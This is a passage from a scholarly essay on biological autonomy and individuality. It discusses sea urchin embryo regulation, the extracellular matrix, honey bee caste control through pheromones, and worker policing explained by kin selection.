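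At first each half divides as if the other were still attached. When a whole embryo has 16 cells, a half has eight, with half the usual number of each size. The half then forms a flat sheet instead of a ball. The edges of the sheet rise to make a cup, which closes into a sphere and becomes a small blastula. This brings the two ends of the body together, so a gene that marks the front is active almost next to one that marks the back. Six hours later the two genes are active at opposite poles again.

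To find out which end had moved, Suzuki and colleagues dyed cells at the original front. In about 79% of the halves, the dyed cells ended up on the side of the body, and a new front formed elsewhere. The back mostly stayed where it was. When they blocked β-catenin, a protein that carries the Wnt signal into the cell nucleus, the dyed cells stayed at the front. Intact embryos use Wnt to lay out the body from front to back, and the halves evidently use it again to correct the layout. Cells that would normally have formed the front became something else, which is good evidence that their fate depends on signals and not on a fixed programme inside each cell.

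Signals explain only part of the recovery. The sheet still closed when Suzuki and colleagues also disturbed several signalling pathways during closure. The cells pull it shut by contracting at one end and sticking tightly to their neighbours. When a drug stopped them from assembling the protein fibres they contract with, every half stayed cup-shaped. The closing is therefore self-organized, while the correction of the body axis comes closer to regulation.

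The embryo can also make up for the loss of the micromeres, whose descendants produce Delta. *Gene Regulatory Network Interactions in Sea Urchin Endomesoderm Induction* notes that the gut and mesoderm eventually develop without them. *Nuclearization of β-catenin in ectodermal precursors confers organizer-like ability to induce endomesoderm* shows that other cells can take over their role. In its experiment, researchers isolated the top half of an embryo, which normally produces mostly skin, and added two top-half cells in which they had activated β-catenin. Within three days, the combined cells had developed into what looked like a normal pluteus larva. The Swedish embryologist Sven Hörstadius had earlier obtained similar results by treating the added cells with lithium.

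Autonomy does not require this kind of recovery. Suzuki and colleagues mention that the early embryos of comb jellies and tusk shells cannot recover this way, and those animals are organisms too. The experiments are valuable because they show what the signals can do when the usual arrangement of cells is gone.

### Acting as one body

A group of cells might control its own construction and still not act as a unit. Two of the three philosophers who compared *Nostoc*, *Volvox* and the sea urchin later took up this problem. They call a living system an agent if it changes its surroundings in ways that help maintain the system. In a multicellular body the cells are also agents, so what looks like an action of the whole may only be the sum of what the cells do.

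They examine four cases and accept only the jellyfish. *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium, hunts other microbes in groups of around 100,000 cells, but each cell responds only to its immediate surroundings. The swimming of *Volvox* is likewise the sum of what its cells do separately. A Venus flytrap closes a leaf in about a tenth of a second, but each trap works alone, so one may be digesting an insect while the next is open. In a jellyfish, a net of nerve cells coordinates the contractions of tissues all over the body, so the same tissues can produce slow swimming, a quick escape or the capture of prey.

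Nerves act quickly and reach particular targets, while a hormone affects every cell with a matching receptor. Their electrical activity can also change without altering the metabolism of the body's other cells, so this activity is dynamically decoupled from that metabolism. In jellyfish and their relatives, nerve cells also release small proteins that regulate growth and development, so the nervous system helps to control how the body is built as well as how it moves.

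The two philosophers add that the body's organization depends in turn on its behaviour. Swimming and hunting bring in food and keep the nervous system active. The philosophers argue that an animal prevented from acting would eventually lose its nervous system and then its whole organization, even if it were fed. They support this strong claim with a general argument rather than an experiment.

Even if they are right about animals like jellyfish, this cannot be a condition for second-order autonomy in general. A sea urchin embryo at 20 hours already steers its own development but has no working nervous system, and sponges never have one. By this standard, the embryo would be an autonomous body that is not yet an integrated agent, and a sponge would be an autonomous body that never becomes one.

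### The space between the cells

In *Understanding Multicellularity*, Bich, Pradeu and Moreau (2019) object that most accounts of multicellular life, including the one based on the sea urchin's signals, focus too much on cells and neglect the extracellular matrix, a mesh of large molecules that cells secrete around themselves. The matrix holds cells in place, stores signalling molecules until something releases them, and affects what cells do through its stiffness. On a stiff matrix, for instance, two proteins called YAP and TAZ stay active in the nucleus, where they help control cell division. On a softer matrix, they stay outside the nucleus and the cell can break them down.

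The stiffness of the surrounding matrix can greatly affect the shape that cells form. In experiments that Bich and colleagues cite, normal breast cells in a soft matrix arranged themselves into hollow spheres one cell thick. In a stiffer matrix they formed solid balls, and in an even stiffer one they began to migrate. The experimenters set the stiffness, but in the body cells set it themselves, partly with enzymes that add or alter links between the matrix fibres.

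Many cells together make the matrix of a tissue, and it constrains what each of them does. It therefore fits the requirement for collectively made constraints better than Delta does, since a single cell can make Delta and a neighbour can receive it. Bich and colleagues go further and treat the matrix as a means of control, because its effects change with the state of the tissue. That seems right when enzymes adjust the matrix in response to particular conditions. But the matrix also stiffens with age, which makes it harder for immune cells to move through it. This stiffening is not regulation, because it does not help the body cope with anything.

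They also doubt that differences between cells can identify an organism. A film of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* has at least nine cell types that arise through signals between cells, while hydra, a simple animal, has 20. They think a body with only one type of non-reproducing cell could be integrated if the matrix provided the rest of the integration, and they suggest *Volvox* as an example. This gives *Volvox* too much credit, because its jelly mostly holds cells in place. By their own distinction, a constraint that limits a process in a fixed way is structural, and control requires one whose effect varies with conditions.

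The matrix does not explain every change of shape either. Suzuki and colleagues had to remove a layer of matrix that normally surrounds the embryo to separate the first two cells, and they considered whether its loss made the halves flatten. But halves that kept the layer also flattened.

### Is the line arbitrary?

A critic can reasonably object that Arnellos and colleagues do not specify how independent a regulator has to be. They call the sea urchin's regulatory mechanisms "sufficiently independent" of processes inside the cells, and those of *Nostoc* and *Volvox* "not sufficiently diverse and recursive". Even Delta is not fully independent of cell division. It separates pigment cells from gut cells only because a division moves some cells out of its reach. If that division came later, more cells would presumably stay in contact with it long enough to become pigment cells.

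To make the comparison more exact, researchers can disturb growth or division and see whether the pattern of cell types survives. Heterocysts have trouble forming without cell division, but sea urchin embryos develop well from half the usual material. According to *Optimized protocols for generating half-sized embryos from separated first two blastomeres*, 60% to 90% of the separated cells of the green sea urchin developed at least as far as gastrulation, and the region that makes Chordin adjusted to the smaller body.

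The opposite test is to disturb a signal and see whether the cells' basic processes continue. When Suzuki and colleagues blocked β-catenin in the halves, the dyed cells had a different fate, but the halves lived long enough for the researchers to find those cells when gastrulation would normally be under way.

These comparisons are rough, because halving an embryo is a different disturbance from blocking division. They support ranking the sea urchin's development as more decoupled than that of *Nostoc*, but they do not show where on that ranking autonomy begins. The critic is right that any exact threshold would be partly a convention. The branching of signals is a firmer basis for the distinction, because Nodal leads to BMP2/4, which switches on different genes in different cells, and nobody has found a comparable sequence in *Nostoc*.

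### Plants and fungi

Arnellos and colleagues describe development as a process in which all the cell types come from a single fertilized cell. This fits animals better than other organisms. A strawberry plant can grow from a runner, and many fungi grow from spores produced without fertilization. One could easily drop that part of the description, but the decoupling requirement is harder to adapt to plants.

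Most animals build their organs early, but a plant keeps adding organs throughout its life. Growth is its main way of responding to its surroundings, and so most of what there is to regulate in it. A plant puts out more roots where the soil is rich and more shoots where there is light. Each growing shoot also promotes the development of the vessels that connect it to the roots, so shoots compete for water and nutrients.

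A test that looks for signals between separate cells is difficult to apply to many fungi. They consist of long threads in which the walls between compartments have pores or are missing, so the contents can flow from one part to another. The sea urchin embryo also has a small region like this, where skeleton-forming cells fuse into one continuous network as they build the skeleton.

Other work on the organizational account accommodates these organisms. Bich (2024), in *Biological Organization*, includes plants and fungi among the living systems that communicate with one another and coordinate their activities. Bich, Pradeu and Moreau also note that nearly all many-celled systems have channels that distribute water and nutrients, but only animals have nervous systems.

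The objection therefore succeeds against the parts of the criterion that come from animal embryos, and it counts against treating nerve-like control as a general requirement. It is weaker against the requirement of decoupled regulation itself. In a plant, a signal that depends on conditions in one place may regulate growth in another. Applying the requirement to plants would mean looking for such regulators throughout the organism's life, including long after the embryonic stage.

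## The honey bee colony and its control over castes

In his 1911 paper *The ant-colony as an organism*, the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued that a colony acts as a unit, keeps its identity over time without merging with its neighbours, and develops in stages instead of forming when solitary insects gather. In some species the colony is also the unit that reproduces, since most of its members never do. Wheeler later used the word "superorganism" for a colony that is an organism in its own right. In a passage that *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* quotes, he compared the castes of an ant colony (groups of members with different bodies and tasks) to the tissues of an animal. He compared the queen to an egg, because she contains the potential of every other member.

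Biologists now call such colonies eusocial. Their generations overlap, their members share the care of the young, and most of their workers do not reproduce. The western honey bee, *Apis mellifera*, lives in colonies of tens of thousands. Unlike the cells of a sea urchin, the bees have separate bodies. The colony has no nerves or organs of its own, so any control over it has to work through what the bees pass to each other.

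The idea of the superorganism lost favour after the 1960s, when researchers came to prefer explanations in terms of genes. David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober revived it in 1989 as an idea about natural selection. In their account, a colony is a superorganism if selection between colonies outweighs selection among the members within them. Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno object in *Revising the Superorganism* (2019) that this revived only half of Wheeler's idea, because he was also interested in physiology, or how the members work together from day to day. On physiology, most researchers think that nothing above the level of the insects controls the colony. Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson wrote in 2009 that a colony "lacks command and control by a still higher-level system" and must therefore be self-organized.

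### Order without a controller

Ants of the genus *Pheidole* show how a colony can correct itself without any such control. In many species, the workers come in two physical types, soldiers and minor workers. Soldiers give off a pheromone (a chemical that affects other members of the same species) that keeps larvae from developing into soldiers. If a colony has too many soldiers, there is more pheromone and fewer larvae become soldiers. If it has too few, more larvae do. Over a few generations of workers, the ratio returns to a level that suits the colony without any ant counting the soldiers.

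Response thresholds explain how workers might share out tasks in a similar way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hive's pollen shortage grows by one unit an hour, and that three bees start collecting pollen when it reaches 2, 5 and 8 units respectively. At 2 units the first bee collects enough to stop the rise. The other two never start, so they are free for tasks they respond to more readily, such as fetching water. If a bird eats the first bee, the shortage climbs to 5 units and the second bee takes over. Natural differences between bees are enough to divide the labour, and Canciani and colleagues accept that experiments have confirmed this.

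Even robots can produce this kind of order. In 1999 Owen Holland and Chris Melhuish gave a group of robots a few rules for when to pick up a frisbee and when to leave it, based on its type and whether it touched another one. After several hours the robots had built a cluster mainly of one type. Some ants also sort their young into clusters, and they may need rules no more complicated than these.

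Canciani and colleagues accept that colonies contain self-organized processes like these. They argue that in honey bees a second set of signals adjusts those processes, and that this amounts to control by the colony over its members. Their two examples are the jobs that workers do at different ages and the production of queens.

### From nurse to forager

A worker honey bee changes jobs as she gets older. Between spring and autumn, she is a nurse from about day 2 to day 11 and feeds the larvae, the queen and other bees. From day 11 to day 18 she is a nest worker and builds comb, ventilates the nest and turns nectar into honey. After about day 18 she is a forager and collects nectar, pollen and water outside.

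A worker's body changes with her job. The hypopharyngeal glands in her head are large when she is a nurse and produce the jelly she feeds to others. In a nest worker they are smaller and make enzymes for processing nectar, and in a forager they are small and inactive. Two substances drive much of this change. Vitellogenin, a protein that nurses need to make jelly, is plentiful in a young adult and suppresses juvenile hormone. As vitellogenin declines with age, juvenile hormone rises and suppresses vitellogenin in turn, so the change accelerates once it begins. There is good evidence for the hormone's role in earlier experiments described in *Effects of social environment and worker mandibular glands on endocrine-mediated behavioral development* (Huang, Plettner and Robinson, 1998). Bees treated with the hormone foraged early. Bees without the glands that make it foraged late, and giving them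 a substitute for the hormone removed the delay.

These ages are only typical, because other bees in the hive can speed up or slow down a worker's progress. In 1992 two of the three researchers set up colonies made up entirely of young bees. Between 5% and 10% of these bees began foraging at 6 to 10 days old, well before the usual age. When the researchers added foragers from elsewhere, this early foraging mostly stopped. This happened even when the added foragers could not leave the hive, so the young bees were probably responding to the foragers themselves rather than to the food they brought in. Adding young bees from another colony had no such effect.

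Huang and Robinson (1996), in *Regulation of honey bee division of labor by colony age demography*, then changed the mix of ages in more ordinary colonies. They removed some of the foragers from one colony and the same number of bees of all ages from another. In all three trials, young bees started foraging earlier in the colony that had lost only foragers. They also kept foragers at home with artificial rain from a sprinkler, and young bees started foraging later in two of three trials.

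Huang and colleagues studied how older bees keep younger ones from foraging early by rearing bees for their first week inside working colonies, some of them in cages. Bees behind a double screen could smell the colony but not touch anyone. They had more juvenile hormone than free bees and were more likely to forage early. Bees behind a single screen, who could touch antennae and exchange food with the colony, fell in between. Full inhibition of young bees therefore seems to require physical contact as well as smell.

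### Ethyl oleate

In *Regulation of behavioral maturation by a primer pheromone produced by adult worker honey bees*, Leoncini, Le Conte and colleagues (2004) looked for chemicals that foragers carry in larger amounts than nurses do, and found a likely candidate for the inhibitor, ethyl oleate. Foragers had about 30 times as much of it as nurses in the crop, the pouch in which a bee carries nectar and from which she feeds others. When foragers ate carbon-labelled sugar, the label turned up in the ethyl oleate in their crops, so the bees make it themselves.

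Leoncini and colleagues ran 14 trials over two years, in France and Illinois, to test whether ethyl oleate affects the age at which bees begin to forage. Each trial used three colonies, each with 500 one-day-olds, 500 nurses and 500 foragers. Every colony received a gram of sugar candy a day. One colony's candy was plain, another's contained 0.21 milligrams of ethyl oleate, and the third's contained ten times that dose. The colonies had no larvae, and in place of a queen each had a plastic strip that released as much synthetic queen pheromone as one queen does. The researchers recorded the ages at which the first 50 of the marked young bees began to forage.

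Both doses delayed foraging overall. At least one dose had a significant effect in each of the 14 trials, though the high dose did so in only nine and the low dose in eight. The team had spent several years testing other extracts and chemicals with mostly inconsistent results, so this consistent delay is fairly strong evidence.

The doses did not differ significantly in their effect, which fits poorly with the feedback explanation. If ethyl oleate matches the number of foragers to the colony's needs, more of it should cause a longer delay, at least over some range. Leoncini and colleagues suggest that bees differ genetically in their sensitivity, or that some ate more candy than others. Both doses may also have been too large to show a difference. The low dose was about 140 nanograms per bee per day, more than twice the 62 nanograms they found in a forager's whole body.

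### Sorting the signals

Canciani and colleagues divide the influences on a worker's development into two kinds. A first-order signal is tied to the process it affects. A second-order signal modulates that process from a source that is dynamically decoupled from it. (The orders here belong to signals, and a second-order signal can exist without second-order autonomy.) They classify the signals as follows:

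| Signal | Source | Effect on workers | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juvenile hormone | Each worker | Moves her on to the next job | First |
| Vitellogenin | Each worker | Keeps her in nursing | First |
| Ethyl oleate | Foragers | Holds nest workers back from foraging | First |
| Queen pheromone | Queen | Holds back nurses and nest workers | Second |
| Brood ester pheromone | Older larvae | Holds back nurses | Second |
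| E-β-ocimene | Young larvae | Moves nest workers on to foraging | Second |

Ethyl oleate passes between bees, but it is first-order because workers produce much of it only after becoming foragers. The amount in the hive therefore depends on how many bees have already made the change it inhibits. The soldier pheromone of *Pheidole* is first-order for the same reason. The queen and the larvae, by contrast, do not belong to any worker caste, and the queen is normally always present. Their signals can therefore change what existing workers do without the mix of workers changing first.

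Second-order signals could set the share of foragers that feedback among workers then maintains, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that young bees stop becoming foragers once the total inhibition in a hive reaches 30 units, and that each percentage point of foragers contributes one unit. If the queen and larvae contribute nothing, the colony settles at 30% foragers. If a storm then kills half the foragers, inhibition falls and young bees mature early until the share is back at 30%. If older larvae contribute 10 units, the colony settles at 20% instead, which leaves more bees at home to feed the larvae.

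Leoncini and colleagues described a similar division of roles but drew almost the opposite lesson. They describe the signals of the queen and the larvae as a steady "baseline" inhibition, and say that ethyl oleate tracks changes in the workforce. In their view, the discovery gave "critical validation for a model of self-organization". The disagreement is therefore more about whether setting the baseline counts as control than about what each chemical does. A baseline that never changed would fail Bich and colleagues' test for regulators, even if it were independent of the workers, because it would not respond to anything.

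Larval signals affect workers in a more complicated way than the table suggests. Leoncini and colleagues note that a low dose of brood ester pheromone makes workers forage earlier, and a high dose makes them forage later. *Honeybee aging as an emergent property of a self-organizing dissipative system* gives the reverse, with plentiful brood raising juvenile hormone and scarce brood lowering it. The effect of E-β-ocimene is clearer. *E-β-Ocimene, a Volatile Brood Pheromone Involved in Social Regulation* reports that it makes workers start foraging earlier but doesn't change the activity of their hypopharyngeal glands.

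Ethyl oleate is also one of the ten ingredients of brood ester pheromone, and makes up about a fifth of it. This classification depends on what causes the amount to vary, so the same molecule is first-order when it comes from a forager and second-order when it comes from a larva. But a young bee presumably cannot tell which source the molecule came from, so within her body there may be no difference between the two kinds of signal.

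### Foragers that go back to nursing

Honey bee colonies reproduce by swarming, in which the queen and a large share of the workers leave to build a new nest. No new workers emerge there for at least three weeks, and by the time larvae need feeding, most of the bees are older than typical nurses. Some of them go back to nursing, including bees that have already foraged. Their juvenile hormone levels fall and their hypopharyngeal glands grow back. According to *Behavioral Reversion and Dark–Light Choice Behavior in Workers*, their wax glands grow back too.

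Researchers can produce the same reversal without a swarm. For *A Comparison of Digital Gene Expression Profiling and Methyl DNA Immunoprecipitation*, they collected about 2,000 foragers at the entrance of a hive and put them into a new one with a queen and two frames of larvae. They moved this hive more than 7 kilometres away, presumably so that the foragers would not fly home. After 48 hours, some of the foragers had their heads in cells containing larvae, and the researchers collected these as reverted nurses.

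Canciani and colleagues suggest that second-order signals may cause the reversal in a swarm. Queen pheromone and brood ester pheromone would lower juvenile hormone in some of the older bees, allowing vitellogenin to recover and the glands to work again. E-β-ocimene would counteract these pheromones and keep enough bees foraging. One of the earlier experiments is evidence against part of this explanation. When Huang and Robinson set up colonies of only old bees with no brood, juvenile hormone still fell and the hypopharyngeal glands still regenerated in all three trials.

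The reversal can evidently start without signals from larvae. A new swarm could hardly rely on them, since it has to build comb before the queen can lay eggs, which then take three days to hatch. The queen's pheromone might contribute, and so might the foragers themselves. If a colony had far too many foragers, each would be exposed to a lot of the inhibitor they produce, ethyl oleate. The foragers' effect on each other remains a guess, because Leoncini and colleagues tested ethyl oleate only on young bees that had not yet foraged.

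*Social inhibition and the regulation of temporal polyethism* supports the simpler explanation with a mathematical model. The model includes only each bee's internal development and the inhibition of that development by other workers, yet it reproduces the link between age and job, the balance between hive work and foraging, and a colony's recovery after a sudden change in its mix of ages. So a colony may not need signals from the queen or the larvae to keep its castes in proportion, although these signals may well help match the workforce to the number of larvae.

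### How workers make a queen

Queen production is a better case for Canciani and colleagues. Any fertilized honey bee egg can become a queen or a worker, and adult workers determine which through the cells they build and the food they give the larvae. They build large, vertical cells for future queens and small cells for future workers. A developing queen grows much larger than a worker and would not fit in a small cell.

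Nurses feed a larva in a small cell on brood food, a mixture of jelly, honey and pollen. A larva in a queen cell receives royal jelly and pollen. In experiments, newly hatched larvae that ate only royal jelly developed into queens, and those that ate brood food developed into workers. Royal jelly has this effect partly because it is more nutritious and partly because it suppresses an enzyme that attaches small chemical tags to DNA. The tags affect how the larva uses her genes, and having fewer of them sets her on the path to becoming a queen.

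Cell size and diet are second-order signals in Canciani and colleagues' scheme. They come from adult nest workers and nurses, and they alter how larvae develop. The colony always has some bees in both castes, so it can supply either kind of cell or food at any time without waiting for larvae of one type to build up. A *Pheidole* colony, by contrast, has to wait for its soldiers to become more or less common. The comb is also a clear example of a constraint that the collective makes. Many workers build and maintain it, and it stays unchanged as it limits how much each larva can grow.

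The common wasp, *Vespula vulgaris*, produces queens with much less control than the honey bee. Its fertilized eggs can also become queens or workers, but its workers have no castes and feed no special diet to future queens. When the queen is old, a change in her pheromone causes workers to build layers of large cells. These layers are the last to be built and the nearest to the entrance, so returning foragers reach the larvae there first and feed them most often. By then the colony also has more and larger workers, who bring in more food. Canciani and colleagues attribute the extra nutrition to self-organization, and the only second-order signal in the process comes from the queen.

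### When the queen dies

These differences matter most when the queen dies. For the wasp, Canciani and colleagues rely on observations from a 1964 doctoral thesis by N. B. Potter. Workers without a queen stop building comb and almost stop foraging. They begin to lay eggs, but often lay several in one cell, so few adults emerge. They also turn to cannibalism.

A honey bee colony that loses its queen can raise a new one if it has suitable larvae from fertilized eggs. Nest workers convert the cells around some of these larvae into queen cells, and nurses feed the larvae inside royal jelly and pollen. Foragers keep working because the larvae still give off their signals, and the colony stays largely cohesive while the new queen develops.

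Some of this contrast between wasps and honey bees supports the self-organization account equally well. Wasps depend on one individual for most of their coordination and lose it when she is gone. Honey bees get their signals from several sources, so the loss of one does less damage. A believer in self-organization would predict this, since systems without a centre tend to survive the loss of any one part. The comparison also covers only two species, which differ in many ways. For example, a common wasp colony normally lasts a single season, so there may have been weaker selection for a way of replacing its queen.

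The rearing of the new queen is harder to explain as mere robustness, because nest workers and nurses change their behavior in a way that repairs the specific damage. In a network that is only robust, the remaining members would continue what they were doing.

Losing the queen's chemical signals prompts workers to raise new queens. *Elevated virus infection of honey bee queens reduces methyl oleate production* describes a field trial in colonies without a queen. Colonies that received no pheromone had the most queen cells in use, while those given both the queen's mandibular pheromone and methyl oleate had significantly fewer. With the mandibular pheromone alone, the reduction in cells containing a larva and royal jelly was not statistically significant. This agrees with *New insights into honey bee (Apis mellifera) pheromone communication*, in which Maisonnasse, Alaux and colleagues (2010)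 note that the mandibular pheromone does not produce the full response that bees show to a live queen.

Workers therefore start to raise a new queen when the old one's signals disappear. Queens with virus infections produce less methyl oleate, so workers may also be able to detect a queen who is alive but failing. Each worker responds to the chemicals that reach her, and together these responses lead to the queen's replacement. Canciani and colleagues make this process sound more mysterious than it is when they write that workers build queen cells when "the colony" requires queens.

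### Decoupled, or part of a slower loop?

The queen and the larvae live on what workers feed them, so there is reason to doubt that their signals are decoupled from the workers. Nurses rear larvae, larvae release pheromones, and the pheromones affect how many workers remain nurses. This feedback loop is like the one through ethyl oleate, but an extra link makes it slower. *E-β-Ocimene, a Volatile Brood Pheromone Involved in Social Regulation* attributes the balance between nurses and foragers to "a colony-level feedback network". Canciani and colleagues appeal to the different time scales of the signals and the workers' internal development. This difference cannot show that a signal is independent, because a slow feedback loop also runs on a different time scale from its parts.

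A similar problem arises with the queen's pheromone. The number of workers can change how much each bee receives, and through that the jobs they do, but Canciani and colleagues treat the queen as a constant presence whose influence does not depend on changes in the number of workers. If a colony grows from 20,000 to 40,000 bees while she produces the same amount of pheromone, each bee receives half as much on average. *Honeybee aging as an emergent property of a self-organizing dissipative system* describes the consequence as a "demographic feedback loop", in which juvenile hormone rises in some workers as the pheromone thins out, and they begin to forage.

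Canciani and colleagues' best defence is that a regulator may depend on a process for its upkeep and still vary independently of it. Bich and colleagues' bacterial switch, CheY, counts as decoupled even though metabolism builds and powers it. CheY also belongs to a loop, because a bacterium that changes direction meets different chemicals, and its receptors respond to them. If depending on food or belonging to a loop disqualified a signal, no organism would have any regulation. The test is whether the signal can change for reasons other than a change in the process it affects.

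Queen rearing passes this test. A larva's diet depends on whether the colony has a healthy queen, and a queen may die of an infection or accident unrelated to the larva's growth. The larvae have some influence, since *Olfactory coding in honeybees* reports that their esters can lead nurses to produce more royal jelly and to accept new queen larvae. But the loss of the old queen's signals starts the process, and the workers' response deals with that loss. This comes close to meeting all of Bich and colleagues' requirements for a regulator.

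The balance between nurses and foragers is a weaker case, because the number of larvae depends partly on how many nurses there are to feed them. Collison's *A Closer Look* reports that in a 2011 experiment by Sagili, Pankiw and Metz, colonies given a low dose of brood pheromone grew faster and had more foragers, which started foraging younger. The pheromone can evidently adjust the workforce in a way that helps the colony when it varies independently of the larvae. But the researchers added this pheromone themselves, and in a colony left to itself, the pheromone may be much less independent of the larvae.

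Canciani and colleagues attribute "a certain form of individuality" to the colony, a weaker claim than the word "superorganism" might suggest. They call the colony a reproductive unity without reservation, but a physiological and developmental unity only to a certain degree. That caution seems right, since they examined two processes out of many and only one shows clearly decoupled control. They also mention that large colonies use less energy per gram than small ones, just as large animals use less than small animals, but this does not show what coordinates the bees.

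They add that the colony changes its members, because a honey bee cannot survive outside it. This is compatible with second-order autonomy, because a bee, like a cell in a body, still maintains itself through its own constraints.

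## How wholes suppress defectors, from egg-laying workers to cancer cells

Honey bee workers cannot mate, but they have ovaries and can lay eggs. In bees, wasps and ants an unfertilized egg develops into a male, so a worker can have sons without a mate. Most of the harm falls on the colony, because she spends time laying that she could have spent on other work, and her son eats food that could have gone to the queen's offspring. Any whole whose members can still reproduce is vulnerable to this kind of defection. If members differ in ways that their descendants inherit, the kinds that put more into their own reproduction and less into shared work tend to spread within the group, even if the group does worse as a result.

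Most workers nevertheless lay no eggs. *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* (Strassmann and Queller, 2007) traces the usual explanation to the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who pointed out in 1964 that a gene can spread by helping relatives that carry copies of it. By his rule, selection favours an act if r<sub>b</sub> × b is greater than r<sub>c</sub> × c, where b is the number of young gained, c is the number lost, and each r is the actor's relatedness to the young in question. Suppose a worker gives up two sons, related to her by 1/2, and the queen can then raise five more males, the worker's brothers, related to her by 1/4. The gain is 5 × 1/4 = 1.25 and the loss is 2 × 1/2 = 1, so selection favours helping. If the queen could raise only three more males, selection would favour laying.

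### Sons, brothers and nephews

Relatedness here means the chance that a gene picked at random from the worker is also in the male because both inherited it from the same source. A female bee has two sets of genes, one from each parent. A male has one set, all of it from his mother, and he passes the whole set to every daughter. For a worker, this gives:

- Her own son: she passes on half her genes, so the chance is 1/2.
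- A brother: half her genes came from the queen, and the queen passes each of these to a given son with a chance of 1/2, so the chance is 1/4.
- A sister: the queen's side again gives 1/4. The other half of the worker's genes came from her father. A sister with the same father has all of these, and a sister with a different father has none. If the queen has n mates who father equal shares of the workers, two workers share a father with a chance of 1/n, which adds 1/(2n).
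- Another worker's son: his mother passes on half of what she shares with the worker, so the chance is 1/8 + 1/(4n).

| Mates (n) | Own son | Brother | Another worker's son |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.15 |

A worker is less related to another worker's son than to a brother when 1/8 + 1/(4n) is below 1/4, which happens when the queen's number of mates, n, is greater than 2. For any number of mates, a worker is most closely related to her own sons. When the queen has more than two mates, selection therefore favours workers that lay eggs and workers that eat other workers' eggs.

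In real colonies, n is the effective number of mates, which is lower than the actual number if some males father more workers than others. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each male's share of the workers. A queen whose three mates father 80%, 10% and 10% of her workers has an effective number of 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5. Although she has mated three times, her workers are more closely related to each other's sons than to their brothers.

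Whether workers gain by eating each other's eggs also depends on how many of the queen's sons grow up in place of the workers' sons. If the queen has ten mates, 100 sons of other workers count for 15 (100 × 0.15). Workers then gain by eating those eggs if the colony can raise more than 60 extra brothers as a result, since 60 × 0.25 is also 15. If the queen has one mate, the same 100 eggs count for 37.5, and the colony would have to raise more than 150 extra brothers.

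### Workers that eat other workers' eggs

Honey bee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so their workers should police one another. Ratnieks and Visscher (1989) tested this in *Worker policing in the honeybee* by giving colonies eggs laid by queens and eggs laid by workers. Ratnieks describes the procedure in *Male Production*, a lecture for students at the University of Sussex. The queen-laid eggs came from colonies with a queen, and the worker-laid eggs from colonies without one. The researchers used forceps to place the eggs in neighbouring cells of a comb built for rearing males. They then put the comb into another colony, above a mesh that its queen could not pass, and checked it at intervals.

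In a study of 15 honey bee colonies, all discriminated against worker-laid eggs, and many of these eggs were gone within an hour. *Reproductive conflict in honey bees* (Visscher, 1996) reports that fewer than 1 in 100 worker-laid eggs survived to develop. The colonies also removed about 55% of the queen-laid eggs within a day, but handling with forceps and placement in unfamiliar combs probably caused much of this apparent waste from policing. When researchers later left queen-laid eggs in place, workers removed only 9.6% of those in male cells over two days, and the queen soon refilled most of the empty cells.

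Very few workers' sons grow up in ordinary colonies. Visscher showed this in 1989 using queens that carried two copies of a gene for pale body colour and had mated only with normal males. All of the queens' sons were pale, but half of the workers' sons were normal-coloured, so any normal-coloured male had to be a worker's son. Workers were the mothers of about one male in a thousand.

That figure could mean that workers hardly ever lay, or that they lay often and other workers eat the eggs. To find out, Visscher identified the mothers of nearly 2,000 newly laid male eggs from four colonies, using an enzyme that differed between the queen and most of her workers. About 2% of eggs up to two hours old could not have been the queen's, compared with about 0.3% of eggs collected after a 16-hour night. He also found that workers removed about 2.6% of the remaining worker-laid eggs each minute, so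 half were gone in under half an hour. From these numbers, he estimated that workers lay about 7% of male eggs, though his data were compatible with anything from 4% to 14%.

Workers lay 7% of the male eggs but produce only 0.1% of the adult males, which implies that a worker's egg is roughly one seventy-fifth as likely as a queen's male egg to become an adult. Only about 1 worker in 10,000 lays these eggs, or three or four in a colony of 35,000. The colony's near-complete reproductive harmony therefore results partly from ongoing conflict.

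Policing also seems to discourage workers from laying. Ratnieks presents a comparison of nine wasp species and the honey bee in which fewer workers lay eggs where workers or queens destroy a larger share of worker-laid eggs. A worker whose eggs will almost certainly be eaten gains more by helping to rear relatives. The deterrent is imperfect. In several studies, a substantial minority of workers in colonies with a queen had partly developed ovaries, and colonies with more such workers were less productive.

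### Is relatedness the reason?

The theory's predictions extend beyond the honey bee. In 2006, Ratnieks and Tom Wenseleers published a comparison of 109 species of ants, bees and wasps. They found worker policing in all seven species with behavioural data in which workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only seven of 34 species in which they are not. Workers' sons averaged 0.14% of males in species of the first kind and 14% in the others.

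The seven exceptions still need a cause other than relatedness. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* contrasts the relatedness explanation with an efficiency explanation, in which workers police because egg-laying by workers reduces the colony's production of young too much. By the calculation for a single mate, workers would still benefit from policing if letting workers lay 100 eggs meant losing more than 150 of the queen's sons, or the equivalent in other young.

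Neither relatedness nor efficiency explains every case. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that workers of the carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus* leave worker-laid eggs alone in young colonies and eat them in large ones, although relatedness stays the same as the colony grows. Efficiency doesn't explain this pattern well either, because egg-laying by workers would do the most harm to a young colony. Workers in young colonies do not seem to lay eggs, though, so there may be nothing to police.

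Experience affects policing in the same species. In *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* (2024), groups of workers without a queen at first ate nearly all the worker-laid eggs they received. After nine weeks, 77% of such eggs survived a day in groups that had lived with worker-laid eggs, compared with 24% in groups that had lived with queen-laid eggs and 18% in groups that had seen no eggs. Ants evidently learn, in part, which eggs to accept. This could weaken policing when a colony needs it, because workers surrounded by defectors' eggs would come to tolerate them.

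### The Cape honey bee

Cape honey bees, *Apis mellifera capensis*, live along the southern coast of South Africa. Their workers can lay female eggs without mating because, as an egg forms, two products of the cell division fuse and restore the double set of genes. Beekman, Good and colleagues (2002), in *A non-policing honey bee colony (Apis mellifera capensis)*, point out that Cape workers are therefore as closely related to worker-laid eggs as to queen-laid ones, so they have less reason to police. To test this, the researchers moved eggs of both kinds into three Cape colonies. The paper's title refers to one colony that did not police.

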